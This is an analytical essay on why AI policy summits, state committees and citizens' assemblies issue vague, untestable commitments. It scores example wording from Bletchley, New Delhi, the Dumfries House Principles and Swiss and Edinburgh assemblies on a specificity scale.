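# Vague consensus in AI policy workshops: causes, costs and remedies

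## Kinds of forum and what makes a commitment testable

Governments, companies, universities and charities regularly bring people together to work out how society should govern artificial intelligence, in summits of ministers, panels of scientists, assemblies of residents, and workshops that last a day or two. A forum is any such gathering that deliberates and then issues a text. The text usually outlasts everything else about the meeting, so its wording determines what anyone can later hold the participants to. Many forums choose wording so loose that no later event could show that a participant had broken the commitment.

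Suppose sixty people from ministries, AI companies, universities and campaign groups hold a two-day workshop on AI policy, and their closing statement calls for "more transparent governance". A year later a journalist asks whether they kept to it. One company points to a web page of principles it has put up. Another has stopped publishing its test results but has set up an ethics board, which it counts as a different sort of transparency. A ministry has done nothing and replies that nobody set a date. The campaign groups had assumed the call was meant for others. The journalist cannot show that any of them broke the statement, because it names nobody and gives no baseline for measuring "more".

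### Four kinds of forum

A summit brings together ministers or heads of government, sometimes with company executives. One government hosts it, as Britain did for the first summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The participants issue a joint declaration, which they address to themselves and the public rather than to a higher body.

An expert panel is a group that a government or international body appoints for its expertise, and it reports to whoever appointed it. The UK Climate Change Committee is a well-studied example from outside AI. Parliament created it through the Climate Change Act of 2008 to advise policy-makers in the national and devolved legislatures, and it reports every year. *Assessing the substantive outputs of deliberative minipublics* (Szymaniak-Arnesen and Gąsiorowska, 2025) draws on an earlier study in which Dudley, Jordan and Lorenzoni coded each piece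 of the committee's advice, noting among other things whether the committee had to repeat it in later reports.

Members of a citizens' assembly need no expertise. Organisers pick residents by lottery and invite experts and interest groups to brief them, and the members then discuss the matter and vote on recommendations. (Researchers call assemblies and similar bodies "deliberative minipublics".) The recommendations go to the public authority that commissioned the assembly, but what it undertakes to do with them varies a good deal. Szymaniak-Arnesen and Gąsiorowska report that Polish assemblies tend to come with a political promise that the executive will carry out the recommendations. The British assembly on social care that Poole and Elstub (2025) followed in *Mini-publics and policy impact analysis* advised select committees of the House of Commons, which can themselves only advise the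 government. Ireland's assembly contributed to the process that led to constitutional change and legal abortion, according to Carnegie UK's *Deliberative democracy in action*. Assemblies base their claim to represent the wider public on the lottery. Spada and Peixoto (2025) dispute that claim in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, partly because the samples are small and few of the people invited accept.

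A multi-stakeholder workshop is a short meeting of people from government, companies, research and civil society who issue joint findings. The convener, which may be a university, a foundation, a company or a public agency, chooses the participants. Often nobody has asked for the findings, so the convener publishes them and sends them to people it hopes will read them. Some similar forums are permanent. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, relies on advice from a standing community of companies, governments and users, and its documents are useful for working out what a recommendation should contain.

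A forum that continues to exist after publishing its text can check what came of it. The Climate Change Committee, for example, can report a year later on what became of its advice. Assembly members disperse, and Carnegie UK describes most mini-publics as one-off or ad hoc exercises. Workshop participants disperse too, so texts from both assemblies and workshops have to include their own arrangements for checking.

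### The stages they share

Every forum starts with a remit, the question and limits that its convener sets. An assembly's remit serves the same purpose as an ordinary authority's legal basis, though Szymaniak-Arnesen and Gąsiorowska point out that members sometimes stray beyond it, as when a list of transport recommendations includes one on the city's greenery. Conveners also decide how to turn the remit into a timetable, a list of speakers and rules, and *Gatekeepers or Guardians?*, an article on the governance of mini-publics, treats studying these choices as a way to hold conveners accountable for them.

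Participants then take in evidence from briefings, papers or testimony, and discuss it in plenary or at small tables. Discussion produces far more ideas than a text can hold, so somebody merges them. In workshops, a facilitator often does this by theme clustering, which means grouping individual notes under a common heading. The forum decides what to endorse, perhaps by consensus, where a text passes only if no participant objects, or by supermajority, where it passes with a set share of votes above half, such as 75 or 80 per cent. Someone drafts the sentences. Follow-up begins when the recipient has the text. For example, Poole and Elstub traced each social care recommendation separately to find out whether public authorities accepted it, rejected it, ignored it or turned it into something else.

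The order can vary. At summits, officials negotiate most of the declaration before the ministers arrive, so much of the drafting comes first. A proposal can also lose its detail along the way. A participant may write "companies should report incidents within 15 days" on a note, but if only the heading above it, "transparency", reaches the drafter, the final text calls for transparency.

### The parts of a testable commitment

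A commitment is testable if an outsider can tell whether it was kept. It specifies who will do what, by when and to what standard, what evidence would settle the matter, and who will check.

The actor in a commitment is whoever has to carry it out. Szymaniak-Arnesen and Gąsiorowska argue that an assembly can hold only public authorities to account, so a recommendation aimed at anyone else is a "wishful guideline". That suits Polish cities, where the mayor's office commissions the assembly and answers to it. It fits AI badly, because private companies build and run most of the systems and their representatives often sign the text. A company that signs a commitment counts as an actor here, even if voters can't remove its board.

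To be testable, a commitment needs a verb that describes something outsiders can see. Dudley and colleagues searched the climate committee's advice for "action points", clearly worded future actions with active verbs such as "plan", "evaluate" or "monitor". But an active verb is not enough if the activity happens in private. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a ministry is monitoring a risk, but they can check whether it has published a report.

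A threshold can show whether enough has been done only if readers know what it applies to. One Polish assembly recommended insulation techniques that would achieve at least a class A reduction, but the members did not specify whether they meant public or private buildings. Szymaniak-Arnesen and Gąsiorowska therefore judge the recommendation imprecise.

Without a deadline, an actor who has done nothing can always say that the work is still to come. ICANN gives its review teams a form on which they must choose between implementation within six months, within twelve months, or in more than twelve. The last option is weak because it has no end point. The teams must also name the responsible parties, set a target for success and explain how to measure it, which covers most of the evidence part of a testable commitment. Notes from an ICANN community discussion suggest why a form seemed necessary.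 One comment on earlier recommendations was that "it's like somebody said something and you just put it in". The notes also include a proposal to assign each recommendation a champion who would follow it through.

Forums most often leave out the checker, so the actor judges its own work. The problem came up at ICANN in September 2018, when a team was reviewing how the organisation had dealt with an earlier set of security recommendations. ICANN stated in its slides that "all of them are implemented". In an email to the rest of the team, *Please review the first 5 SSR1 recommendations for the call tomorrow*, claffy (2018) wondered whether the reviewers should also record how hard it was to find out if that was true. Several people involved in the Polish assemblies raised the same worry with Szymaniak-Arnesen and Gąsiorowska, saying that officials could exploit loose wording to announce success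 without doing what the members had intended.

### Scoring a text

The available scoring methods all come from fields other than AI policy. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, developed the specificity scale to grade policy statements that 44 students wrote about the minimum wage and about hiring domestic or foreign workers. They adapted it from Rachel VanSickle-Ward's coding of American state laws on mental health. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, VanSickle-Ward uses separate coding schemes for mental health coverage, individual development accounts (a type of subsidised savings account) and California bills, which shows that what counts as detail depends on the subject. Ravi and colleagues reduced her approach to four general steps.

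| Score | What the statement contains | Example on the minimum wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0, aspiration | Nothing that anyone would oppose | "We should make the economy better" |
| 1, direction | A direction, without figures or a mechanism | "Minimum wage should be raised" |
| 2, one concrete parameter | A number, a threshold or a defined condition | "Raise the minimum wage to $15" |
| 3, several linked parameters | Details of how the change will happen, such as who pays, who enforces it or when it phases in | An $18 minimum, with a 10 per cent tax on the top 1 per cent to fund it and stipends for small businesses |

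The scale gives higher scores for policy detail, which is not quite the same as testability. In Ravi and colleagues' second example of a 3, states match minimum wages to the local cost of living, small businesses that cannot afford the rise receive tax breaks, and highly skilled workers get help with student debt. The proposal has several parts but no figures or dates, and people could honestly disagree about which businesses "cannot afford" a rise. The plain demand for $15 scores only 2, yet anyone could check the law to see whether a government had met it. A score of 0 is therefore good evidence that a statement can't be checked, but a score of 3 is much weaker evidence that it can.

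Two members of Ravi's team and Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, scored specificity almost identically, with a kappa of 0.90 (kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, and 1 is perfect). But they scored the same twelve statements that the human coders had used to refine the instructions, so the figure probably overstates the scale's reliability. In a test closer to real conditions, Szymaniak-Arnesen and Gąsiorowska coded 65 actual recommendations as precise, partly precise or imprecise, and reached 75 per cent agreement without first meeting to resolve their differences. The two numbers are not directly comparable. Still, anyone who scores real forum texts should expect a fair amount of disagreement, and should not read much into a gap of a few tenths of a point between two forums.

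Poole and Elstub's measurability category is closer to what the journalist wanted to know. It rates checking whether someone has met a recommendation as easy, medium or impossible. On this scale, "more transparent governance" is impossible to check. Poole and Elstub adapted the category from Benton and Russell's 2013 classification of parliamentary committee recommendations.

A reader can judge from the wording alone whether a commitment is specific, but whether it is measurable also depends on what information exists. "Halve the number of serious AI incidents by 2028" contains a number and a date, but nobody can check it unless someone already counts serious incidents consistently. "Publish a list of serious incidents every January" is easy to check even in a country with no such count. Szymaniak-Arnesen and Gąsiorowska have a similar category, "verifiable", but left it out of the core of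 their framework because they regard it as a matter of interpretation. They are probably right that no formula will produce the answer. A practical substitute is to ask two strangers, after the deadline, whether the commitment was met and see whether they agree.

### Vague, general, weak and non-binding

Complaints about forum texts tend to run these four faults together, and the remedies differ.

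A statement is vague if a reader cannot tell which acts would satisfy it. *Laws as blades* (2025), a framework for comparing legislation, lists typical vague terms, including "several", "occasionally", "considerable" and "such measures". A general statement covers many people or cases, and it can still be completely clear. "Every company that releases an AI model must publish its test scores on the day of release" applies to thousands of firms and leaves little room for argument. *Laws as blades* scores the range of topics, actors and policy tools in a law separately from its precision. It calls a broad, precise law a Swiss army knife, a broad, imprecise one a machete, a narrow, precise one a scalpel, and a narrow, imprecise one a scythe. If a forum's statement is vague, asking for something "less general" may lead the forum to drop half its subjects and leave the vague wording in place.

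A statement is weak if it demands little. A company that already publishes an annual report can promise to publish next year's by 31 March, and the promise will be precise and easy to measure but will change almost nothing. Poole and Elstub therefore grade the degree of policy change (none or small, medium, large) as a separate category, and Dudley and colleagues likewise judged ambition separately. Anyone pushing a forum towards testable wording should watch for weak promises, because the easiest way to comply is to promise what one already does.

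In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues divide the legal character of international agreements into obligation, which means that rules or commitments legally bind states, precision, which means that the rules define the required conduct unambiguously, and delegation, which means that third parties are given authority. These vary independently, so a voluntary commitment, a public promise that carries no legal penalty, can specify exact dates and figures, while a statute can require companies to take "appropriate" measures without defining the term.

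Uncertainty about what "appropriate" means ends sooner in a statute, because a court can eventually rule on it, whereas no judge will interpret a workshop's closing statement. Legislators can leave some terms vague because they delegate the remaining decisions to somebody else. People drafting a non-binding text usually have nobody to delegate to, so they have to settle in the wording what a legislature could leave to the courts.

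### Rewriting "more transparent governance"

The workshop's phrase scores 0. Participants could raise the score by one step by writing "AI companies should publish more about their safety testing". Readers would then know roughly who should do what. But a company could comply by adding a paragraph to its website, or claim to comply without publishing anything new because it had already published "more" than its rivals.

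Adding a deadline brings the sentence to 2: "AI companies should publish their safety test results within 30 days of releasing a model." The journalist can now check whether a company published results on time. It is still unclear which companies this covers and whether a one-line summary counts as results.

For a 3, the drafters could add linked conditions: "AI companies with more than a million users will publish their safety test results within 30 days of releasing a model. Smaller companies will have 90 days, and an industry fund will help them with the cost." This is a recognisable policy, with a size limit, two timetables and a source of money. An outsider would still have trouble checking it. Many companies do not disclose how many users they have, the promise has no start date, and no company has agreed to it. Only the company knows which safety tests it ran, so it could also leave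 out embarrassing ones without anyone noticing.

A version with all six parts might read:

> Each company that has signed below will publish on its website, within 30 days of releasing any AI model to the public in 2027, the model's score on each of the five tests in the annex. On 1 February 2028 the university that hosted this workshop will publish a table showing which scores appeared on time.

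The actors are the signatories, the action is publishing, and the threshold is five scores for each model. The deadline is 30 days after release, the evidence is the web pages, and the checker is the university. Because the annex lists the tests, an omitted result would show as a blank in the table. A company might still claim that an updated model is not a new one, so the annex would need to define a new model. The university can check only that a score was published, because checking its accuracy would require an auditor with access to the model.

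The rewritten sentence covers much less than the phrase it replaces. It leaves out complaints procedures, government purchasing, the work of company boards and every company that declined to sign. It also gives no duty to the ministries taking part, and if the participants want them to have one, they will have to write a separate sentence that names them.

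## How specific the results of AI summits, committees and panels have been

Real AI forums publish wording much like the invented workshop's. One American state committee advised legislators to "enact legal protections against misuse of AI". In December 2026 several large technology companies helped produce principles under which AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design". Such phrases are easy to find, but measuring how common they are requires a complete set of documents and a consistent way of reading them. For AI, the closest thing to that is a study of committees in the US states. The summit declarations are far better known, but they are a poorer guide to frequency.

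The scores below use the specificity scale. They are the author's own, and no second reader has checked them. A term such as "high-risk" counts as a concrete parameter only if the quoted words define it. A clause that describes AI without proposing action scores 0.

### Eighteen US state committees

Congress has not passed a general law on AI, so American states have acted on their own, and many began by appointing a committee to study AI and advise the legislature or the governor. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) tried to collect every report these committees had published. They combined terms for a branch of state government, for AI and for a committee into 64 search phrases, entered them into Google state by state, and checked the top ten results each time. They left out committees set up by courts, because courts mostly interpret existing rules. They found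 committees in 31 states, 18 of which had released at least one report. The reports are 5 to 100 pages long, and the oldest is Vermont's, from 2020.

The researchers stopped searching a state once they had found a relevant committee, so they may have missed a second one there. Even so, the 18 reports probably include nearly all those that existed at the time, which makes them a better basis for general claims than a few famous texts.

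To build their coding scheme, the team chose seven of the reports at random. Three researchers read the same report, pairs of researchers read the other six, and the team then met to settle its differences. One member applied the codes to all 18 reports and showed the results to the rest. The team found no suitable framework to compare the recommendations against, so two researchers grouped them into themes and revised the themes until they agreed.

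Migineishvili and colleagues conclude that "many" recommendations were under-specified. By this they mean that committees used terms such as "high-risk", "misuse" or "transparency" without explaining what the terms would mean in practice. In the previous section's terms, such recommendations are vague. The researchers did not count the vague recommendations, though, so "many" could mean a third of them or nearly all. They also chose which ones to quote. Four of those quotations show the range:

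| State | Wording | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia | "continue statewide efforts to monitor and update state law" | 0 | It names no law and no change, and hardly anyone opposes keeping the law up to date |
| Arkansas | "enact legal protections against misuse of AI" | 1 | It asks for legislation but leaves open what counts as misuse |
| Texas | "mandate risk assessments for high-risk AI deployment by public and private actors" | 1 | It names a duty and who would bear it, but everything depends on what "high-risk" covers |
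| Connecticut | "permanent advisory committee composed of representatives from industry, academic, and government" | 2 | It describes a body and its membership, without a date or powers |

The recommendation about misuse almost certainly comes from Arkansas, although Migineishvili and colleagues attribute it to Alaska. Their map shows no AI committee in Alaska, and their list of reports abbreviates Arkansas to "AK", Alaska's postal code.

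The Arkansas recommendation deserves more than a 0 because it asks for legal protections. Nobody is in favour of misuse, but some people do oppose new legislation, and Vermont's committee did not recommend new regulations specific to AI "at this time". Vermont's conclusion is easy to understand and check, although it asks the state to do nothing.

Connecticut has the highest score in the table, but its proposal to create an advisory committee is perhaps the least ambitious. An outsider could check in a few minutes whether the state had created the committee, but the committee's existence would not change how anyone uses AI. The researchers noticed a wider pattern in which committees mainly recommended more deliberation, data collection or committees. They attribute this to trouble with definitions. Some reports never defined AI, and few distinguished generative AI, which produces text or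 images, from AI in general.

That explanation is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the reports. A committee may also call for further study because its members disagreed or because it ran out of time, and final reports seldom record the reason. Some committees were only asked to study. Oregon's was asked to examine terms and definitions that legislators might later use, so a report full of definitions fulfilled its task. Committees do sometimes notice the problem. Colorado's noted a need for "more specifically defining" which decisions count as "consequential" under the law, which suggests that legislators had left the statute vague too.

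Vague wording also made it hard to hold the committees to their own advice. New Jersey's committee urged the state to "promote public engagement and inclusivity in AI". Of the 35 outside participants who informed its work, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. Migineishvili and colleagues rightly present this as a gap between principle and practice, but nobody could call it a breach, because the committee had not said how many people from which groups would count as inclusive.

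The researchers scored how thoroughly committees discussed the benefits and risks of AI in nine sectors. For each sector, they gave a report 0 if it left out the benefits, 1 if it mentioned them in passing and 2 if it discussed them at length, and they scored the risks in the same way. With 18 reports, benefits and risks could each total at most 36 per sector. In government services, benefits scored 30 and risks 21. In health, the totals were 23 and 17, and no report mentioned any risk from AI in agriculture. Benefits scored higher than risks too consistently across sectors and states for chance to be a likely explanation. This matters for the recommendations because a committee that has described a harm only in passing has little material for writing a precise rule against it.

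### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed the first declaration of the AI summit series, resolving to work together to ensure "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible AI that is safe". This scores 0 because no government would sign up to the opposite and the clause gives no test for any of the four adjectives. Jonathan Berry, then Britain's AI minister, seems to have seen the problem straight away. According to Data Center Knowledge's *Global Adversaries and Allies Reach First Agreement on Containing AI Risks*, he told a reporter that the next step was to ask "What are the real implications of this?"

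The declaration ended with a much firmer sentence, in which the signatories looked forward to meeting again in 2024. That scores 2 because it contains a date. They did meet, in South Korea, where AI companies also made commitments. The only part of the Bletchley text that an outsider could easily check was about the next summit and had no bearing on how anyone would build or use AI.

Later hosts changed the summits' focus. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, describes how the summits began with the existential risks of the most advanced systems and had broadened to AI's practical impact by the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), written by attendees from another think tank, describes the same move from safety towards adoption and development. When each summit takes up a different subject, no summit has an obvious occasion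 to ask whether governments did what they had agreed to do at the last one, even though each host may have good reasons to choose a new theme.

The New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact has seven headings, which the organisers called chakras. They include human capital, trustworthiness, energy efficiency and the use of AI in science. Under trustworthiness, the declaration states that "secure, trustworthy and robust AI is foundational to building trust", as quoted by Brookings. This scores 0 because it proposes no action. It is also nearly circular, since it amounts to saying that trustworthy systems help people to trust them.

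The verbs elsewhere in the declaration are just as undemanding. According to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), a report from the Indian state broadcaster, the governments "have taken note of" a charter on spreading access to AI, which they described as voluntary and non-binding, and of a voluntary platform for exchanging good practice. They also recognised that a set of voluntary principles would guide them towards efficient systems. A government has taken note of something as soon as it signs, so outsiders have nothing to check afterwards. The signatories did promise to keep cooperating to turn their aspirations into "concrete actions", but that promise does not specify the actions.

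The summit did produce some documents. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, a summary from a project that supports civil society groups in digital policy, mentions a playbook on workforce development and another on AI infrastructure. Readers can check whether a playbook exists and how good it is, but it would be harder to find out whether any ministry has followed it, because following it is voluntary.

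Even the number of endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration varies between reports. India announced 88 endorsers on 21 February, which the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, broke down into 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, and The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave the new total as 91. By that count, the endorsers are 89 countries and two organisations, so the headline's "91 Nations" is slightly wrong.

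Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* (2026) gives 89 countries and the EU, which is consistent with a total of 91 if its reporter left out the second organisation. Brookings writes that the United States "joined 91 countries and international organizations", which read strictly makes 92, but CADE also gives a total of 91. The best-supported count is 88 on the day and 91 soon afterwards. That count includes the United States, which had not joined the statement from the Paris summit a year earlier.

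### The New Delhi companies' commitments

At the same summit, AI companies separately made the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, from the Indian news agency IANS, lists Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket as the Indian participants, alongside global developers. Both commitments are voluntary, but they are more demanding than the governments' declaration.

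One is titled "Advancing Understanding of Real-World AI Usage". According to Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), the companies agreed to analyse and publish anonymised, aggregated information about how people use their systems. That scores 1, because it gives a clear direction without a date or a quantity. It is still more useful than most clauses with that score, because if a company had published nothing after three years, a journalist could say so. IANS describes the commitment in weaker terms, as a promise to "work to generate evidence" for policymakers, which a company could do entirely in private.

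The other commitment concerns testing AI systems in more languages. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "clear, albeit nonbinding, requirement" and credits it to years of research and advocacy. The requirement is clear because it names an action that a company either performs or doesn't. But Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* notes that the initiative lets companies choose their own tools and evaluation methods, so a company could pick an easy test. The commitment scores 1, and would score higher if the companies agreed on a common set of tests or a minimum number of languages.

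### The Dumfries House Principles

The most recent text is a set of ten principles published on 4 December 2026 by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions of international affairs. That September, King Charles III had invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, a country house in Scotland. About 30 people were expected, including Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit*. Ditchley then ran further confidential talks, and Constantin (2026), in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*, reports that it developed the principles there.

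Because the talks were confidential, outsiders cannot follow how the wording changed. The King mentioned "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", but the public record does not show whether anyone proposed a deadline or a threshold, or who objected to it.

It is also hard to tell who signed the Dumfries House Principles. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) lists people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and other companies as contributors, alongside people from government, universities and charities, but does not call them signatories. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* does use that word, relying on the BBC. Faisal's *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026), published on a small technology site, reports that the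 principles carry no list of signatories. Ditchley's announcement quotes George Osborne of OpenAI as saying "We welcome the Dumfries House Principles", but a company can welcome a text without undertaking to follow it. The foundation's own wording is the best guide here, so the companies are better described as contributors. The principles may therefore lack something a testable commitment needs, which is a named person or organisation that has agreed to carry it out.

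Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists all ten headings, none of which contains a company's name, a date or a quantity. Two of them are "Prudence at the frontier is common sense" and "The benefits of AI and its burdens should be shared fairly". The heading that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design" scores 0. Its grammatical subject is AI, so it places no duty on any person or firm. LaCasse writes that developers "will build" such models, which is a natural reading but a much stronger promise than the heading makes.

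Journalists also disagreed about the heading "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate":

- The Reuters report in The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) has humans keeping responsibility for the decisions with the greatest consequences.
- In the Associated Press report that ran as ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), humans must always be in control of the technology.

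A company that lets an AI agent handle routine customer refunds without supervision would satisfy the Reuters version but break the Associated Press version. Experienced reporters read the heading in these different ways on the day of publication, which is direct evidence that it is vague.

The text under the headings is more specific. Thesis9, drawing on Politico, reports that each principle comes with "practical implications". One is that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in the most consequential decisions about them, in fields such as medicine, schooling, the courts and security. A patient or student could ask for this. It scores 1 because it leaves open which decisions are the most consequential, a question Colorado's committee also raised about its state's law. It would score 2 if the drafters had listed the decisions.

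Ditchley says that it did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system, so it would be unfair to criticize the text for not doing so. Some contributors see the detail as work for others. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said that it is up to engineers to turn the principles into practice, which means being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life and testing and monitoring systems as they change. The headings omit these details, among others.

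### Firmer examples, and how far the evidence reaches

Some forums do produce dated proposals. Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics* reports that a joint committee of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, called for a citizens' assembly on AI and made 85 recommendations in its first interim report on the subject. One was to set up a National AI Office by August 2026. That recommendation scores 2 because it gives a date and a named body, so anybody can check whether an office with that remit was open by the end of August.

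The committee may have taken its deadline from the EU's AI Act, which already bound Ireland and most of which was originally due to apply in August 2026. The committee could also only advise. A parliamentary committee risks little by naming a month for the government to meet, whereas a minister who signs a summit declaration is setting a deadline for his or her own department. This may be one reason why recommendations can be more exact than commitments. Companies do sometimes accept deadlines for themselves, however. In the United States, the AI companies that made the White House's Joint Commitment have since agreed to dated tasks.

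The Irish example may be as unrepresentative as the vague ones, because somebody picked it out. A dated recommendation makes a good news story, and the other 83, which the article doesn't describe, may be specific or vague. Journalists and researchers write about famous summit texts because heads of government or kings were present, and such occasions may encourage more general language than an ordinary working group does. Three declarations cannot show how the hundreds of lesser-known workshops on AI word their findings.

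Scoring a text by a single clause is also a problem, because the score depends on which clause is chosen. A critic could quote Bletchley's adjectives and score the declaration 0, while a defender could quote the line about meeting in 2024 and score it 2. Averaging every sentence would not solve this, because a long preamble would lower the score of a text that also contained one excellent promise. For somebody who wants to hold the signatories to account, the firmest clause about AI itself is probably the most useful one to score, since a sentence with an actor and a date can be checked whatever surrounds it. On that basis, the New Delhi companies' commitments and the practical implication about human appeal each score 1.

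The available evidence suggests that vague wording is common in state committee reports and in the headline sentences of AI summits, but it doesn't give a percentage. It also doesn't show whether AI forums are vaguer than forums on housing or transport, because Migineishvili and colleagues compared the state reports with academic writing about AI risks, not with committee reports on other subjects. The 18 state reports would be a good place to start a proper count. Researchers would have to split each report into separate recommendations and ask two people to rate every one, as Szymaniak-Arnesen and Gąsiorowska did for the Polish assemblies.

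### Plans for 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in the series, in Geneva in 2027, according to Brookings. Separately, ABC News reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a global agreement on AI, which leaders would ratify at their summit in Manchester. That summit is due in November 2027, and Burnham has warned that waiting until then would be too slow, according to Thesis9.

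The Prime Minister's Office calls the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact, and in November 2026 it listed the subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Incident disclosure and independent checks would be easier to word precisely than human oversight. Negotiators could require a company to report a serious incident to a named authority within a set number of days, provided that they define "serious", and they could say who carries out an independent check and how often. For human oversight, they would have to decide which decisions need it. The ten Dumfries House headings do not specify this, and Reuters and the Associated Press gave different accounts of it.

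## The question asked and the time allowed

The negotiators of the Manchester Compact will have about a year to settle four subjects. Most AI forums have only a few days to cover many more, and a shortage of time can make a text general even when nobody disagrees.

Suppose the convener of the invented two-day workshop asks its sixty participants how society should govern AI. Two days contain perhaps twelve working hours, and briefings, introductions and plenary sessions take up half of them. If the participants raise eight subjects, each gets 45 minutes. To write a testable commitment on incident reporting in that time, they would have to work out which authority could receive the reports, what the law already requires, how many incidents a given threshold would catch and how long a company needs to investigate one. Possibly nobody present knows any of this. They all favour reporting incidents,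 so they write that down. If the convener had asked only about incident reporting, the participants would have had six hours for it, and the convener could have invited someone who knew the answers.

A broad question causes further trouble when the small groups reconvene. People who spent the day on incident reporting have to endorse a sentence about schools. They can honestly endorse "schools should teach pupils about AI", but they would need to hear evidence before endorsing twenty hours of lessons a year from 2028.

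### Four days in French-speaking Switzerland

In November 2025, EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva held a citizens' assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the 734 people who answered a survey, 177 offered to attend, and the organisers chose 40 of them by weighted lottery.

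The remit was very broad. The organisers wanted to learn the residents' perceptions, concerns and expectations of AI, and then to get concrete proposals for politicians and the wider community. EPFL and a charitable foundation paid for the assembly. No public authority had commissioned it, so no ministry had said what kind of proposal it could use.

On the first day the residents got to know each other, agreed rules for discussion and heard Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center explain how AI works and what resources it needs. They questioned two members of the National Council, the lower house of the Swiss parliament, and began work on a preamble. The second day started with an exercise on equal participation and more expert hearings. In the afternoon small groups proposed issues, and after a preference vote the assembly had eight clusters of issues. On the third day the residents cut the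 eight clusters to five, partly by merging, then split into five groups that each wrote one or two objectives for one issue. They wrote the proposals on the fourth day, which also had to fit in the plenary debate, the votes and the final editing on a large screen.

The residents spent about a day and a half choosing subjects and objectives, some of which a narrower remit could have settled beforehand. The programme also shows no expert hearings on the last two days, so the hearings were over by the time one group knew it would be writing about job losses and another about copyright.

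The organisers count 20 final proposals, though the English translation numbers only 19, and the residents formally approved only the French version. None of the 19 contains a date, a sum of money or a numerical threshold. Nine address "society", which cannot be held accountable. Seven include a list that ends in "etc.", as in a proposal to strengthen research through "calls for proposals, competitions, conferences, universities, etc." The organisers limited each issue to two proposals for society and two for politicians, which may have encouraged the groups to pack several ideas into one sentence.

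Disagreement doesn't explain the result very well. In the survey, 90 per cent of respondents thought that AI systems should always tell users that they are dealing with a machine, and 2 per cent disagreed. Yet none of the proposals includes this clear rule. The proposals on telling human work from AI output cover a label for human creations and copyright instead. The 39 residents who filled in the exit survey also rated their satisfaction with the final report at 10.4 out of 11 on average.

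### One day in Edinburgh

On 26 March 2026, the University of Edinburgh's Data and AI Exchange had 99 participants from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. It was a multi-stakeholder workshop, although the university called it a stakeholder assembly. *Governing the Future* (Edinburgh Futures Institute, 2026) contains the 16 resulting recommendations to the UK and Scottish governments.

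The day had three sessions, on infrastructure, AI adoption, and ethics and governance. Experts opened each session, thirteen in all. Participants then sat at thirteen tables, each with a different open-ended prompt. They talked in pairs and then as a table, and wrote three policy actions on cards, which facilitators grouped on a wall. A speaker from each table then had one minute to sum up. If the prompts changed with each session, participants dealt with 39 questions that day, and only one table of seven or eight people discussed each question, for part of a session. The institute's account of the method mentions no vote on the recommendations. The university wrote them and describes them as "shaped by" the discussions, not a verbatim record.

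The table scores four proposals from each forum on the specificity scale. As before, the scores are one reader's.

| Forum | Proposal | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss assembly | A federal task force on cybercrime with "members of government, police and independent experts" | 2 | It specifies a body and its membership, like Connecticut's advisory committee |
| Swiss assembly | "Tax or levy providers that generate lasting job losses because of AI" | 1 | AI companies would oppose it, but it has no rate and no test for which losses AI caused |
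| Swiss assembly | More funding for sports clubs, theatre and other social activities | 1 | It has a direction but no sum |
| Swiss assembly | "Encourage and rethink career transitions" | 0 | Hardly anyone is against this, and the one mechanism, unemployment insurance, appears only as an example |
| Edinburgh | Require new commercial data centres in Scotland to set up a community benefit trust | 2 | It is clear who has the duty and when it applies, though not how much they would pay |
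| Edinburgh | Publish information on the environmental performance of Scottish AI infrastructure, including water, energy and carbon | 2 | It lists what to publish, without a date or frequency |
| Edinburgh | An infrastructure strategy with a "significantly longer-term planning horizon" | 1 | It asks for longer plans but gives no number of years |
| Edinburgh | "Sustained investment in data and AI skills" | 1 | It has a direction but no sum |

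Edinburgh had a quarter of the Swiss assembly's time and did no worse. Many of its participants worked in the fields they were discussing, and they could borrow existing arrangements, such as the community benefit trusts common at Scottish wind and solar farms. People who already know the subject probably need less time to be specific, so short events are likely to work better for professionals than for residents.

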